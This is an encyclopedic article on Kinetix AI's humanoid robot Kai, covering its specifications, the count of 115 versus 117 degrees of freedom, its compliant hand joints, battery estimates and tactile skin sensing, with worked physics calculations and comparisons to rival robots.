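# Kai, Kinetix AI's humanoid robot with tactile skin

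## The company and the launch in April 2026

Kai is a full-size humanoid robot that Kinetix AI (超维动力), a start-up in Shenzhen, unveiled on 26 April 2026. It stands 173 cm tall, weighs 70 kg and has no face. At the launch, Kinetix AI said Kai had 115 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, such as bending a single joint. The company now gives the number as 117. A tactile skin, which senses where and usually how hard something touches the robot, covers about 80% of its surface. Kinetix AI also writes the name as KAI, KAI Bot or KAIBot.

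A humanoid robot is a machine built roughly like a person, with a head, a torso, two arms and usually two legs. *Humanoid Robots, Part 1* (Maddison, 2025) lists its main components as a body structure, usually made of aluminium or plastic composites, motors that act as muscles, and sensors such as cameras, microphones, gyroscopes and accelerometers. A learned program called the policy turns what the sensors detect into movements.

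Suppose the robot reaches for a cup. Its cameras locate the cup, sensors measure the angle of each joint, and the gyroscope and accelerometers register how the trunk tilts. The policy takes in these readings and outputs a target for every motor, such as the angle the elbow should have a moment later. A small controller at each motor compares the target with the measured angle and adjusts the current to reduce the difference. The arm moves, the readings change, and the cycle repeats many times a second. If the cup is heavier than it looked, the arm lags behind its targets, and the next cycles have to correct for that.

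Errors in this loop can make the robot drop an object, collide with something or fall, because the model's output is the robot's next movement. Ping Luo, one of the company's founders, draws the contrast with language models, whose mistakes produce wrong answers, in *WRC乒乓球局爆火！这家中国具身创业公司，砸出了一套全栈新解法* (2026), a feature by the technology outlet QbitAI on the Chinese portal NetEase (网易).

### Founders and money

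Kinetix AI was founded in September 2025. CRI's *키네틱스 AI 대표 인터뷰* (2026), an interview with the company's head, places its headquarters in Shenzhen. The journalist 许 (2026) names three co-founders in *宇树早期投资人，押注港大教授* ("An early Unitree investor bets on a University of Hong Kong professor"). Luo, the professor in the title, is an associate dean for research in the university's School of Computing and Data Science. Yu Jie (喻杰) led Huawei's driver-assistance project from its beginning until it reached a million vehicles. Zheng Cunyuan (郑存远), who is responsible for the complete robot, previously led the integration of the humanoid IRON at the carmaker XPeng.

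WRC's *Kinetix AI*, the company's exhibitor statement for the World Robot Conference in Beijing, lists SMASH, a table tennis system for humanoids, as its first product, in March 2026. Kai followed in April, about seven months after the company was founded. Zheng's previous job probably partly explains the pace, since a team with no experience fitting motors, wiring, a battery and computers into a human shape would have struggled to do it in that time.

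Gasgoo, a news service covering the Chinese car industry, reports in *Kinetix AI Unveils 115 Degrees of Freedom Full-Size Humanoid Robot "KAI"* that Bluebird Intelligent Control took part in the company's angel round (a start-up's first outside funding), but does not give the amount. On 10 September 2026 Kinetix AI announced an "angel-plus" financing of more than 500 million yuan, roughly 70 million US dollars. Gasgoo's *Seeds* (2026) lists the backers as Vertex Ventures, a venture arm of the Singapore state investor Temasek, Fangguang Capital and Vanshi Capital. The company plans to use the money to iterate faster on data, model and hardware, and to bring products to market.

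By then Kinetix AI had other products to finance besides the robot. They include a headset that records people's movements and first-person video (KAI Halo), a robot hand that it sells separately (KAI Hand), a software platform for training and deployment, and a world model, which is a learned model that predicts what will happen after a given action. The Chinese trade press describes this as a "full-stack" strategy. According to QbitAI, data from people train the model, the model drives the robot, and the results of the robot's actions return to the training system, so a company that lacks any one of these parts can't complete the loop. QbitAI compares Kinetix AI with the American firm Figure, which builds its own humanoids, trains its own model for them and has put them to work in a BMW factory.

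The feature also presents the full stack as a necessity, which is harder to accept because another of its examples, Physical Intelligence, started from the model and wants a single model to run on many different robots. A company can evidently get far in this field without its own humanoid. Owning one lets Kinetix AI control how closely the robot's joints and sensors match those of the people in its recordings.

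### The launch event and its date

Kinetix AI called the launch event "GIFTED". Kai introduced itself and hosted the product announcement, according to a summary of *Why a 7‑Month‑Old Startup Claims Human‑Like Robots Are Key*, an article from the Chinese AI news outlet Machine Heart. Gasgoo calls the format a "robot dialogue".

The launch event establishes that a physical Kai existed in April 2026, but not whether it acted autonomously. The summary's claim that the robot presented its capabilities independently is therefore too strong. The audience would have seen much the same performance if Kai had been speaking lines that staff wrote beforehand and playing back recorded gestures. Gasgoo's launch report does not mention who or what chose the words, or whether an operator was controlling the robot from offstage.

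Kinetix AI unveiled Kai on 26 April 2026, although English-language accounts disagree about the day. Gasgoo's report carries that date, and *Tokyo Robotics showcased a prototype bipedal humanoid robot*, a round-up of the month's new robots by the Chinese industry alliance CNMRA, gives the same day for the press conference. The company's exhibitor statement also puts the launch in April. Humanoid.guide's *Kinetix AI unveils KAI humanoid robot with 115 degrees of freedom*, which draws on the website Interesting Engineering, puts the unveiling on 3 May. That is a week after Gasgoo's report, so it is most likely when the news reached English-language sites.

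### The published specification

The table lists the figures from the launch. A sensing point (last row) is the smallest area of a tactile skin that produces its own reading.

| Property | Figure at launch | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Height | 173 cm | Machine Heart |
| Weight | 70 kg | Machine Heart |
| Top speed | 5 km/h | Humanoid.guide |
| Payload | about 20 kg | Gasgoo |
| Battery | 1.7 kWh, for three hours of two-arm work | Gasgoo |
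| Degrees of freedom | 115, of which 36 in each hand | Gasgoo |
| Sensing points | about 18,000 | CNMRA |

Several outlets repeat these numbers, but they all come from Kinetix AI, so the reports are not independent confirmation. Humanoid.guide's catalogue entry, *KAI*, lists the robot as a prototype and is labelled "Not Verified".

Reports of Kai's payload differ. Gasgoo gives a load capacity of nearly 20 kg, apparently for the whole robot, while CNMRA gives up to 20 kg for each arm. If CNMRA's figure is right, Kai could lift up to 40 kg, well over half its own weight. The lower figure is safer to use, but it also depends on posture. A 20 kg load weighs about 196 newtons. Not counting the weight of the arm itself, the shoulder motors must hold a torque of about 39 newton-metres when the load is 20 cm in front of the shoulder, and about 118 newton-metres when it is 60 cm away. A robot may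 therefore be able to hold a heavy box against its chest but not at arm's length, and the launch figures don't include a posture.

Most of Kai's specifications in the table are ordinary for a humanoid. The Pudu D9, which the Chinese firm Pudu Robotics launched four days after Kai, is 170 cm tall, weighs 65 kg and handles loads of 20 kg, according to CNMRA. The company Humanoid lists its British-built *ALPHA BIPEDAL* at 179 cm and 90 kg, with a payload of 15 kg. Both reach 2 metres per second (7.2 km/h). Kai is the slowest of the three, with the top speed of a person walking briskly.

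Kai differs from the others in its joints, with 115 degrees of freedom compared with 42 for the D9 and 29 for the Alpha Bipedal. Much of the difference is in the hands, which have 36 degrees of freedom each on Kai and 11 each on the D9. The totals are not directly comparable, because Kai's includes joints without a motor of their own.

### What the battery implies

Energy divided by time gives average power, so the battery figures permit an estimate of how much electricity Kai uses. Gasgoo and CNMRA both put the running time at about three hours of work with two arms, and Humanoid.guide has four hours per charge. For a battery of 1.7 kWh, or 1,700 watt-hours:

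- over three hours, 1,700 ÷ 3 ≈ 570 watts
- over four hours, 1,700 ÷ 4 = 425 watts

This estimate covers the power used by everything on board, including the motors, the sensors and the computers that run the policy. It is an upper estimate because a robot normally stops before its battery is empty. If Kai used only 90% of the charge, the figure would fall to about 380–510 watts.

For comparison, Humanoid Hub's *Unitree H1*, an unofficial listing for a Chinese humanoid, lists a 0.864 kWh battery and a running time of one and a half to two hours. That works out at 430 to 580 watts, almost exactly Kai's range. Kai's longer running time would then come from carrying about twice the energy rather than from using less power. The comparison is rough because the H1 weighs only about 47 kg and has 19 degrees of freedom, and the listing does not specify what the robot was doing during that time.

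Kai's running time depends a good deal on the activity. Three hours of two-arm work could mean three hours of standing at a table. The 70 kg robot uses more power when it walks or holds a heavy load away from its body, and the launch reports give no running time for either.

An eight-hour shift in a shop at 425 to 570 watts would use between 3.4 and 4.5 kWh, which is two full charges at the low end and nearly three at the high end. Kai would have to spend part of the day at a charger or change batteries. Three days after Kai's launch, MagicLab, another Chinese maker, announced the MagicBot X1, a humanoid with two batteries that staff can exchange while it keeps running. The launch reports on Kai mention no such system.

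Kai has a semi-solid-state battery, which replaces some of the liquid electrolyte in an ordinary lithium-ion cell with a gel or a partly solid material. Humanoid.guide reports that Kinetix AI chose it to lower the risk of thermal runaway, a chain reaction in which a damaged or overheated cell heats itself further until it catches fire. That is a sensible priority for a robot meant to work next to people, although some risk remains.

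### Intended uses

Kinetix AI intends Kai for shops, reception desks and private homes. Humanoid.guide contrasts this with heavy industrial work and passes on a list of example tasks: sorting goods, assembling products, loading and unloading a dishwasher, folding clothes and threading a needle. AGIBOT, by contrast, presented its A3 humanoid in the same month for manufacturing, warehousing and logistics.

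The choice of setting helps explain some of the odder entries in the specification. In a factory, a fence or a marked zone can keep people away from a robot, and the parts it handles are the same every day. In a kitchen, people brush past, children grab, and a wet glass needs a different grip from a towel. Fingers with many joints are of some use there, as is a skin that registers contact on the shoulder or the back. Speed and great strength matter less, which fits Kai's top speed of 5 km/h.

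However, the list describes goals for the robot. Folding clothes and threading a needle are hard for robots because cloth and thread change shape as the fingers move them, and the number of joints or sensing points does not show that a control policy can handle these changes. Humanoid.guide leaves durability, handling speed and safety validation as open questions. The exhibitor statement also promises robots with "emotional resonance", but the specification includes no measure of it.

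Luo has since described a different main purpose. In 网易's *机器人是具身大模型的「用户」* (2026), an August interview with Machine Heart, he calls Kinetix AI a company for embodied models, meaning models that control robots. According to the interview, its goal is a model and training platform that many makers' robots can use, much as many applications now use the same language model. Kai is the reference body, which the company uses to collect data, develop algorithms and check whether a skill that worked in training also works on a real machine. Luo describes robots as the model's users, and Kai is one of the first.

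The same robot can serve as a reference body for research and as a shop assistant, but the two uses have different requirements. A shop assistant has to be cheap, sturdy and dependable for a whole shift, while a research robot may be expensive and break now and then if it can reproduce human movements that simpler robots cannot. Many of Kai's design choices suit the laboratory better than the shop. The largest is its many degrees of freedom, and according to the interview, each additional one adds cost, calibration work and another part that can fail. During early development, the engineers locked some of the new joints, got basic tasks running without them, and then released the neck, shoulders and waist step by step.

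## Degrees of freedom: what the 115 count, and how the hand works

A degree of freedom is an independent way of moving. A door has one, because the angle of its hinge fixes the position of every part of it. A human elbow also has one, and turning the palm up or down adds a second in the forearm. An index finger has four, because the two joints nearer the tip only bend, while the knuckle bends and also moves the finger sideways.

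The number of degrees of freedom is the smallest number of values needed to fix where all the parts of a mechanism are. If a mechanism has n joint angles and m independent rules that tie those angles together, it has n − m degrees of freedom. For example, a robot finger with three hinges has two degrees of freedom if a rod makes the last hinge bend exactly as far as the middle one, because it has three angles and one rule. Its maker may well list three on the specification sheet, because many makers count the joints instead.

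An active joint has its own motor, so the robot's controller can set its angle. A passive joint has no motor and follows another joint, like the last hinge in the example. A compliant joint has no motor either, but it contains something elastic, such as a spring or a piece of rubber, and bends when a load pushes on it. Under the exact definition, a compliant joint does add a degree of freedom, since its angle can change while all the motors are still. But that angle depends on the load, and the controller can't set it directly.

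Some makers publish both the active and the total degrees of freedom. AgiBot's *OmniHand Technical Specifications* (2026) lists 10 "degrees of active freedom" and 16 degrees of freedom for the same robot hand. Kai's 115 is a total count, like AgiBot's 16.

### From 115 to 117

At launch, each hand had 36 joints, which Humanoid.guide divides into 22 active ones and 14 passive ones that act as mechanical buffers. The two hands account for 72 of the robot's 115 degrees of freedom, leaving 43 for the rest of the body. In August, the interview with Luo on 网易 gave 117 for the whole robot and 37 for each hand, split into 20 active joints, one passive and 16 compliant. That still leaves 43 for the body, so the increase comes from the hands.

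| | April 2026 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Body | 43 | 43 |
| Hand joints with a motor | 2 × 22 = 44 | 2 × 20 = 40 |
| Hand joints without a motor | 2 × 14 = 28 | 2 × 17 = 34 |
| Total | 115 | 117 |
| Joints with a motor, if all 43 in the body have one | 87 | 83 |

The headline figure rose from 115 to 117, but the number of joints that a policy can command fell by four, so the later robot can do slightly less in this respect. The last row assumes that every joint in the body has a motor. This is usual for a humanoid's arms and legs, but the reports do not list Kai's 43 joints one by one.

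Kinetix AI may have redesigned the hand, or it may have counted much the same parts differently. A redesign would make sense, because motors are heavy, expensive and hot, and replacing one with a spring makes the hand simpler. But even people close to the company don't seem to have settled on a number, since one passage of the August interview gives 117 and another mentions controlling 115 degrees of freedom.

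Under the exact definition of a degree of freedom, a passive joint that follows another joint adds none. If the one passive joint in each hand works this way, Kai's total returns to 115. The match with the launch figure would be a coincidence, because the April count divided the hand differently.

### Does Kai have the most?

Machine Heart called 115 the highest number of degrees of freedom publicly reported for a humanoid. In August, Kinetix AI exhibited Kai at the World Robot Conference as the robot with the most degrees of freedom in the world, according to *全球首个人形机器人自主乒乓球完整对局亮相2026世界机器人大会，超维动力KAI全栈具身智能硬核登场* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 雷峰网.

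Kai's claimed total of 115 degrees of freedom is higher than the totals for its best-known rivals. Boston Dynamics (2026) lists 56 for Atlas, its factory humanoid. XPeng gave 82 for the version of IRON presented in November 2025, with 22 in each hand. NEO, a household humanoid from 1X, has 75 according to iFixit's breakdown: 22 in each hand, seven in each arm, six in each leg, three in the neck and two in the spine.

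If only joints with a motor count, Kai's lead is much smaller. Kai has at most 83, IRON would have 82 if a motor drives all of its joints, and NEO has 75. Kai would only tie with NEO if eight of its 43 body joints had no motor. NEO already has more motor-driven joints in its hands. 1X's *NEO’s Hands* (2026) describes all 22 joints in the fingers and palm as fully actuated, which gives NEO 44 across both hands to Kai's 40. (1X advertises 25 per hand because it adds three at the wrist, which iFixit's list most likely includes in the arm.) Kai stays ahead of NEO overall because its body has 43 joints to NEO's 31.

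Atlas is further behind, even after an upgrade. Фокин (2026), in *Робот Atlas остался без мизинца*, reported that in October Boston Dynamics replaced the robot's three-fingered hand, which had seven degrees of freedom, with a four-fingered one that has 13. If the figure of 56 degrees of freedom for Atlas still included the older hands, the new ones would raise it to 68.

As a separate product, Kai's hand no longer holds the record either. 高 (2026) reported in *全球最高自由度灵巧手内部精密仿生结构首次公开* that the Y-Hand M2, a commercial hand based on research at Jilin University, has 38 degrees of freedom. In August, the newly founded Chinese firm 中科慧思 had previewed a tendon-driven hand with up to 37, according to 智东西's *一场发布会亮相4款灵巧手，中科慧思让机器人拥有真正“干活”的手* (2026). The table compares the Y-Hand and Kai's two versions with hands that have fewer joints, including Honda's, from its *Multi-Fingered Hand* product page,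 and the Prima 1 from the Hangzhou company 曦诺未来, which 靖 (2026) saw at the World Robot Conference and described in *直击WRC2026｜灵巧手新品密集发布，传递出什么信号？*.

| Hand | All joints | Joints with a motor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y-Hand M2 | 38 | not given | 高 |
| Kai, August 2026 | 37 | 20 | Gasgoo |
| Kai, April 2026 | 36 | 22 | Humanoid.guide |
| NEO, without the wrist | 22 | 22 | 1X |
| Prima 1 | 22 | 22 | 靖 |
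| Honda | not given | 16 | Honda |
| OmniHand 2025 | 16 | 10 | AgiBot |
| Atlas, October 2026 | 13 | 13 | Фокин |

The middle column ranges from 13 to 38, but the motor column only from 10 to 22. Tesla's figure for the Optimus hand it showed in late 2024 is also in that range, at 22 without the wrist and forearm. Most of Kai's lead over other robots therefore comes from elastic joints. These are useful, as the next part explains, but they are cheap to add, and a competitor could break this kind of record by adding a few more.

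A human hand has 20 or 21 degrees of freedom without the wrist: four in each of the four fingers, and four or five in the thumb, depending on how one treats the joint at its base. Kai's hand has almost the same number of motor-driven joints, 20. The human count leaves out movement in the ligaments and soft tissue, so Kai's 37 degrees of freedom do not make its hand nearly twice as dexterous as a person's. itcanthink writes in *Robot Hands Are Getting Better* that a human hand has about as many degrees of freedom as some entire humanoids. The Unitree H1, for example, has 19.

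### How an elastic joint absorbs a knock

Robot fingers bump into tables, shelves and each other all the time, and a stiff finger takes the full force in its gears. Suppose a fingertip moving at speed v hits the edge of a table, and treat the moving part of the finger as a mass m on a spring of stiffness k. The finger stops when the spring has absorbed its kinetic energy, so ½mv² = ½kx². At that point the spring has compressed by x = v√(m/k), and the force peaks at F = kx = v√(mk).

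With 50 grams of moving mass and a speed of 1 metre per second, the formulas give:

- for a stiff finger with k = 50,000 newtons per metre, a peak of 50 newtons after 1.6 milliseconds, with 1 mm of travel
- for an elastic finger with k = 500 newtons per metre, a peak of 5 newtons after 16 milliseconds, with 10 mm of travel

These stiffnesses are illustrative, since Kinetix AI has not given its own, but they show why the elastic joint works without a computer. A controller that reads its sensors 100 times a second has 10 milliseconds between readings. In the stiff finger, the blow would usually be over before the next reading, and the controller would still have to calculate a response and reverse the motor. The spring starts to give on contact, which cuts the peak force to a tenth and makes the blow last long enough for the controller to respond.

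雷峰网 reports the company's claim that this passive buffering responds far faster than compliance produced by a motor. Physics supports the claim for hands with high gear ratios. A gear with a ratio of N multiplies the motor's inertia, as felt at the finger, by N², so a motor behind a 100:1 gear resists a sudden push a hundred times as much as the same motor behind a 10:1 gear. 1X says that ratios of 100:1 and 200:1 are common in robot hands and uses ratios of about 5:1 to 15:1 in NEO instead. When something hits NEO's fingers, they can therefore push their motors backwards, and the motors register how hard the push was. A low ratio also multiplies the motor's torque less, so the hand needs stronger motors, which 1X puts in the forearm, where there is room.

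Honda's hand detects the force of a collision and yields to it. Honda says on the Japanese version of its page that the hand can strike an obstacle at 1.23 metres per second, the speed of an object that has fallen about 8 cm. Kai's hand is hit with a wooden board at trade shows, but no speed or force is given for those blows, so the two can't be compared.

The position of the elastic part also matters. The tendon-driven hand in *CRAFT* (Lin, Patel and colleagues, 2026) has finger segments of hard plastic and joints of soft, rubbery plastic. The joints bend to fit a surface on contact, while the segments keep their shape. Kai's list of compliant joints suggests a similar idea, with the flexibility concentrated in known places.

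### Holding a load

A hand carrying a shopping bag for ten minutes needs fingers that don't give way. A motor holding a joint in place draws current the whole time, even though it does no mechanical work. One remedy is a self-locking drive, in which the motor can move the finger but the load cannot move the motor. A worm gear or a fine screw can do this. When the bag pulls on the finger, the force pushes the screw backwards, but friction in the thread holds it in place. For a simple screw, this works as long as the tangent of the thread's slope angle is smaller than the coefficient of friction. With a coefficient of 0.15, the slope has to stay below about 8.5 degrees.

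Once the motor has closed the fingers around the handle, the controller cuts the current to almost nothing and the fingers stay closed. Even a power failure would not make the robot drop the bag. But the same friction prevents a finger from yielding to a knock, unless there is an elastic joint between the lock and the fingertip. It also means the motor can't be used to sense what the fingertip touches. 1X says high gear ratios in general cause this loss of sensing, which is one reason NEO's fingers can turn their motors backwards.

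A hand with both a lock and elastic joints could hold a load using little power and still survive a knock. Kai's hand has elastic joints, but neither 雷峰网 nor Gasgoo mentions a lock in its account of the hand, so the company's heat figure is hard to interpret.

### Why heat limits a long grip

In an electric motor, torque is proportional to current, while the heat in the windings grows with the square of the current. Doubling the grip force therefore quadruples the heat. A motionless grip does no mechanical work, so all the electrical power becomes heat, which builds up in a space the size of a human hand. The controller has to reduce the force before the windings get hot enough for their insulation to fail or the magnets to weaken.

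Kinetix AI says that Kai's fingertips can hold with more than 30 newtons, about the weight of 3 kg, and that after ten minutes no part of the hand is hotter than a human body. In a room at 25 °C, this allows a rise of about 12 degrees. The Prima 1 weighs 850 grams, and a hand of that weight made mostly of aluminium would need about 9,200 joules to warm by 12 degrees. Over ten minutes, that is 15 watts for the entire hand if no heat escapes. Some heat does escape, so the true limit would be somewhat higher, but 20 motors could still give off only about one watt of heat each.

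That would be a good result for a hand whose motors have to keep pulling, but unremarkable for one with a self-locking drive, because its motors could be idle for most of the ten minutes. The accounts also leave out the room temperature, the number of fingers that shared the load, and whether anyone measured the temperature of the windings or only that of the surface. A surface reading shows how warm the hand would feel in a handshake, but the motors' lifetime depends on the temperature of the windings.

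Honda reports a fingertip force of 50 newtons for up to 150 seconds. Kai's grip lasts four times as long. If both hands used identical motors and heat grew with force squared, Honda's would produce heat 2.8 times as fast, but Kai's would produce 1.4 times as much in total. The motors are not identical, so this is weak evidence about which hand is better, but it shows why grip force should be compared along with how long the hand can sustain it.

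Designers also limit heat in the hand by moving its motors elsewhere. 1X says that motors in the forearm keep NEO's hand cool enough for continuous work, and Tesla recently moved Optimus's hand motors to the forearm too, according to Dezeen's *1X Technologies designs humanoid hand to "match or surpass human capability"*. The Prima 1 instead has a motor at each joint. According to 靖, this makes heat harder to manage because more motors work at once and the heat has less room to escape. Kai's compliant joints therefore have another advantage, because a spring adds movement to the hand and almost no heat.

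### What compliance costs in precision

A spring that gives way in a collision also gives way when the finger is doing useful work. It moves by x = F/k, so the elastic finger from the earlier example, with a stiffness of 500 newtons per metre, would shift by 2 mm under 1 newton and by 10 mm under 5 newtons. That hardly matters for picking up a towel, but it is far too much for threading a needle, one of the tasks on Kai's list.

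Hands built for fine work are designed for much smaller errors. 1X gives a positioning accuracy of ±0.2 mm for NEO, and AgiBot's sheet says a fingertip returns to the same point within 0.3 mm. 周 and 陈 (2026), in *一只土生土长的杭州灵巧手，如何一亮相就吸引全球目光？*, report ±0.2 mm or better for the Flex 2, a sister product of the Prima 1 with 19 active and four passive joints. To stay within 0.2 mm under a load of 5 newtons, a finger needs a stiffness of at least 25,000 newtons per metre, fifty times that of the elastic finger. The published accounts of Kai's hand give its grip force and temperature but not its positioning accuracy, which would show how much error its 16 compliant joints add.

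A second, less obvious error can occur in the many robot hands that measure the angle at the motor. If a spring between the motor and fingertip bends, the controller miscalculates the fingertip's position and needs another sensor to detect the error. Kai's hand has a touch sensor in each of its five fingertips and a camera at the wrist, which can at least reveal that the finger is out of position.

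Designers can avoid part of the conflict by making a joint soft sideways, where most accidental knocks come from, and stiff in the direction in which the finger grips. They can also preload the spring against a stop, so that the joint stays rigid under small loads and gives way only above a chosen force. In *High-DoF Dexterous Soft Hand With an Enhanced Thumb-Palm Composite Design*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2026) note that softness and too few degrees of freedom often limit soft hands to grasping and prevent finer manipulation. Their design combines soft and rigid parts in the thumb and palm and adds two servomotors at right angles to each other. Kai's design is similar if its 20 motors do the fine positioning and its springs give way only in a collision, but the joint count alone cannot confirm that.

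### Are so many hand joints worth having?

According to Фокин, Boston Dynamics employees tested the value of a fifth finger by fastening their little fingers to their ring fingers for a day and noting what they could no longer do. The team concluded that a fifth finger would not justify three more motors. Without one, the Atlas hand can still turn objects between its fingers and hold a drill while pressing its switch. Alberto Rodriguez, who directs robot behaviour at the company, had defended the earlier three-fingered hand in Popular Science's *Robot hands are becoming more human*, saying that unnecessary complexity lowers reliability, raises cost and slows development.

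Rodriguez was blunter in remarks to the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, calling hands "a ruthless design trade-off" in a passage that Lee (2026) reproduces in *How Atlas’ Four Finger Robot Hand Gets Superhuman Grip and Control*. The magazine adds that hands which fit everything into human size end up fragile, expensive or both, and for now suit only research and demonstrations. Rodriguez works for a company that chose the other option, so he has an interest in this view. But the Chinese trade press reached a similar conclusion at the show in August. 向 (2026) writes in *WRC 上，我们看到的关于灵巧手的真相* that the hands getting into practical use are those with few degrees of freedom. An engineer whom 靖 quotes asked why anyone would insist on five fingers in industry when a three-fingered gripper lasts longer, carries more and costs less.

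1X is the best counterexample. It has already made hundreds of its fully motorised hands on a production line and says it can build 10,000 this year. Its hand, like Kai's, is for the home, where scissors, zips and kettles are designed for five fingers. According to itcanthink, hands need more joints to handle things such as long or thin objects and tools made for people.

The tasks on Kai's own list do not require 36 or 37 joints. Honda's hand threads a needle, tightens small screws with its fingertips and cuts with scissors using 16 motor-driven joints. 1X, whose hand has more motors than Kai's, writes that the allocation of joints matters more than their number and gives priority to a thumb that can face the other fingers. Leaving out a needed thumb joint would hurt a hand more than ten extra springs in the fingers could help it. Kai's many joints may still make the hand more durable or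 help it use human recordings, and the case for them depends on those benefits.

### The neck, shoulders and waist

The 43 joints outside the hands get less publicity, although they account for Kai's lead over NEO. According to the 网易 interview, Kai's extra joints compared with an ordinary full-size humanoid are mainly in the neck, shoulders and waist.

To take something from the back of a deep table, a person turns their head to see it, bends at the waist, slides a shoulder forward and then closes their hand. Kai's neck joints change its viewpoint in the same way, its waist joints let the trunk lean, and its shoulder joints extend its forward reach. If the shoulders are 45 cm above the point where the trunk bends, leaning forward by 30 degrees moves them 22 cm further over the table and lowers them by only 6 cm. A robot with a rigid trunk would need a longer arm, or would have to walk round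 the table, to reach as far.

Luo says the robot is built this way so that it can fit into spaces sized for people and reproduce recorded whole-body human movement with as little loss as possible. People carrying a large box, for instance, often support it with the chest and thighs as well as the arms, and a robot that copied only the path of the hands would lose that part of the movement.

### What extra joints cost, and how engineers release them in stages

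Each added joint gives the policy more postures to choose from, many of them bad. Six numbers describe a hand's position and orientation, so an arm with seven joints has one to spare. This is why a person can keep a palm flat on a table and still swing the elbow up and down. If three more joints in the waist and shoulder can take part, the robot has four to spare, and it can reach almost every hand position with infinitely many postures. Some of these hit the table. Others tip the robot over unless the legs compensate, because leaning the trunk shifts a large part of the robot's weight. The policy has to pick a good posture many times a second without jumping from one to another.

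The hand has the same problem on a smaller scale. Inspire Robots (因时机器人) showed a hand with 24 degrees of freedom in August, after promoting one with 13 the year before. Its staff told 靖 that the additional degrees of freedom required better algorithms, stability and control of grip force.

The extra joints also make calibration harder. Engineers have to measure each joint's exact angle when its sensor reads zero, and small errors grow with distance. An error of a tenth of a degree at the waist moves a hand 90 cm away by 1.6 mm, and errors at the shoulder, elbow and wrist add to that. Errors in the extra joints closest to the trunk have the largest effect, because everything further out moves with them.

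More motor-driven joints also make a fault more likely. If each joint had a 99.9% chance of getting through a week without a fault, a robot with 29 would have a 3% chance of at least one fault that week, and a robot with 83 would have an 8% chance. The hand takes the most damage, but according to 雷峰网, the user can replace a single damaged finger without sending the whole hand back. A faulty waist joint would presumably take the robot out of service.

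Releasing the neck, shoulders and waist in stages made the control problem manageable. The controller locks a joint by holding it at a fixed angle, so the policy has one fewer output to learn. With the new joints partly locked, Kai resembles a conventional humanoid, so methods for conventional humanoids should work on it. If the robot began to wobble or miss its target after a release, the engineers knew roughly which joints to check.

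At most 87 of the 115 degrees of freedom have motors, and the springs in the hands need no control, so a controller never has to handle all 115 at once. The interview presents the staged approach as a way to avoid doing that. Even 87 is a lot to control, but the staged approach has a weakness. A policy that learned to reach with the waist locked may still stretch the arm to its limit and barely move the waist once it is released, unless further training rewards leaning or human recordings show the policy how to lean.

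According to the interview, tests on specific tasks are still needed to show how much the extra joints improve success rates and the use of human data. Kai is well suited to such a test because the waist lock that helped in development also allows a fair comparison. The engineers could train two policies on the same recordings, one with the waist free and one with it locked, and have both clear the same deep table. The difference in success rate would directly measure how much the waist joints help.

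## Tactile skin: what 18,000 sensing points can feel

Kai's tactile skin has roughly 18,000 sensing points, which engineers also call taxels (short for "tactile pixels"), and they detect touches as light as 0.1 newtons, according to Gasgoo. The number of points was unchanged in August, according to 凤凰网科技's *全球首个自主乒乓球人形机器人亮相WRC 2026，超维动力全栈参展* (2026), although Kai had more degrees of freedom by then.

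### Other ways to detect contact

A robot can detect contact without a skin. Many robots measure the torque at each joint and subtract the torque that the arm's own weight and movement should cause, which leaves the torque from outside forces. However, many different contacts can produce the same torque. A push of 10 newtons on the forearm, 30 cm from the elbow, adds 3 newton-metres at the elbow, and so does a push of 15 newtons at 20 cm. The robot can use readings from the shoulder to tell these pushes apart if only one thing is touching the arm, but not if several are.

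Light touches are also hard to distinguish from the weight of the arm. A 2 kg forearm and hand, held level with their centre of mass 20 cm from the elbow, put a torque of about 3.9 newton-metres on the joint. A touch of 0.1 newtons 30 cm from the elbow adds 0.03 newton-metres, less than 1% of that, so the controller would need an extremely accurate model of the arm to detect it.

Some robots have a wrist sensor that measures force in three directions and torque about three axes. *Tactile Robotics* (Luo, Lepora and colleagues, 2025) explains that such a sensor can locate a contact if the controller has the exact shape of the hand. (Luo here is Shan Luo of King's College London, not Kinetix AI's Ping Luo.) The force and torque define a line along which the push acts, and the contact is where that line meets the surface of the hand. This works for only one contact at a time. If someone squeezes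 the hand equally from both sides, the two forces cancel and the wrist sensor reads zero, while a skin would register both contacts.

Proximity sensors respond before anything touches the robot. *Design, Mapping, and Contact Anticipation with 3D-printed Whole-Body Tactile and Proximity Sensors* (Kohlbrenner, Soukhovei et al., 2026) describes a single printed skin that senses both touch and proximity, so a robot can anticipate a contact as well as detect it. The launch reports on Kai mention only touch.

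Fingertip sensors, like the five on Kai's hand, cover a very small area, usually in finer detail than a body skin does. 雷峰网 reports that combining them with the wrist camera matches the common open datasets for robot learning, which makes data from those datasets easier to transfer to Kai. The camera shows an object as the hand approaches, but during a grasp the fingers hide the places where they touch it, so the controller depends on the fingertip sensors. It is unclear whether the 18,000 points include the fingertips, or how many separate readings each fingertip gives.

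### How pressure becomes an electrical signal

The reports from Gasgoo, 凤凰网科技 and 雷峰网 do not name the sensing principle in Kai's skin. The figure of 18,000 points suggests an array of separate sensors rather than one continuous sheet, but several kinds of array would fit that figure.

A capacitive sensor has two small metal plates with a soft layer between them. Its capacitance, the charge it stores per volt, is C = εA/d, where A is the area of the plates, d the distance between them and ε a property of the soft layer. Pressing on the sensor reduces d, so C rises. For plates of 5 × 5 mm with 1 mm of foam between them, C is about 0.4 picofarads. A force of 0.1 newtons would compress a typical soft foam by about 4% and raise the capacitance by 0.02 picofarads. A metre of ordinary shielded cable has a capacitance of around 100 picofarads, so designers put the measuring chip right next to the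 plates. Luo and colleagues list the main weaknesses of this design as electrical noise, crosstalk between neighbouring sensors and hysteresis, which means that the same force gives a different reading depending on whether the pressure is rising or falling.

In a piezoresistive sensor, pressure lowers the electrical resistance of a material. Haptica Sensorics' *Performance Specifications*, a manufacturer's page, describes a common layout with conductive rows on one side of the material and columns on the other. Each crossing is a sensing point. A small processor scans the rows and columns in turn, producing a complete pressure map 120 times a second. These sensors are simple and fairly cheap, and the layout saves a lot of wire.

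Piezoelectric sensors generate a charge when something presses on them. They respond very fast, but the voltage decays under steady pressure, as Luo and colleagues point out. A skin with only this kind of sensor would detect a hand landing on the robot's shoulder, then stop detecting it while it was still there.

A magnetic sensor has small magnets in a soft layer above a chip that measures the magnetic field. Pushing the layer down brings the magnets closer to the chip, which makes the field stronger. Dragging the layer sideways changes the field's direction, so the chip can register sideways force as well as pressure. Outside magnetic fields can ruin the measurement, which is a serious drawback on a humanoid because the electric motors just below the surface of its arms and legs contain strong magnets.

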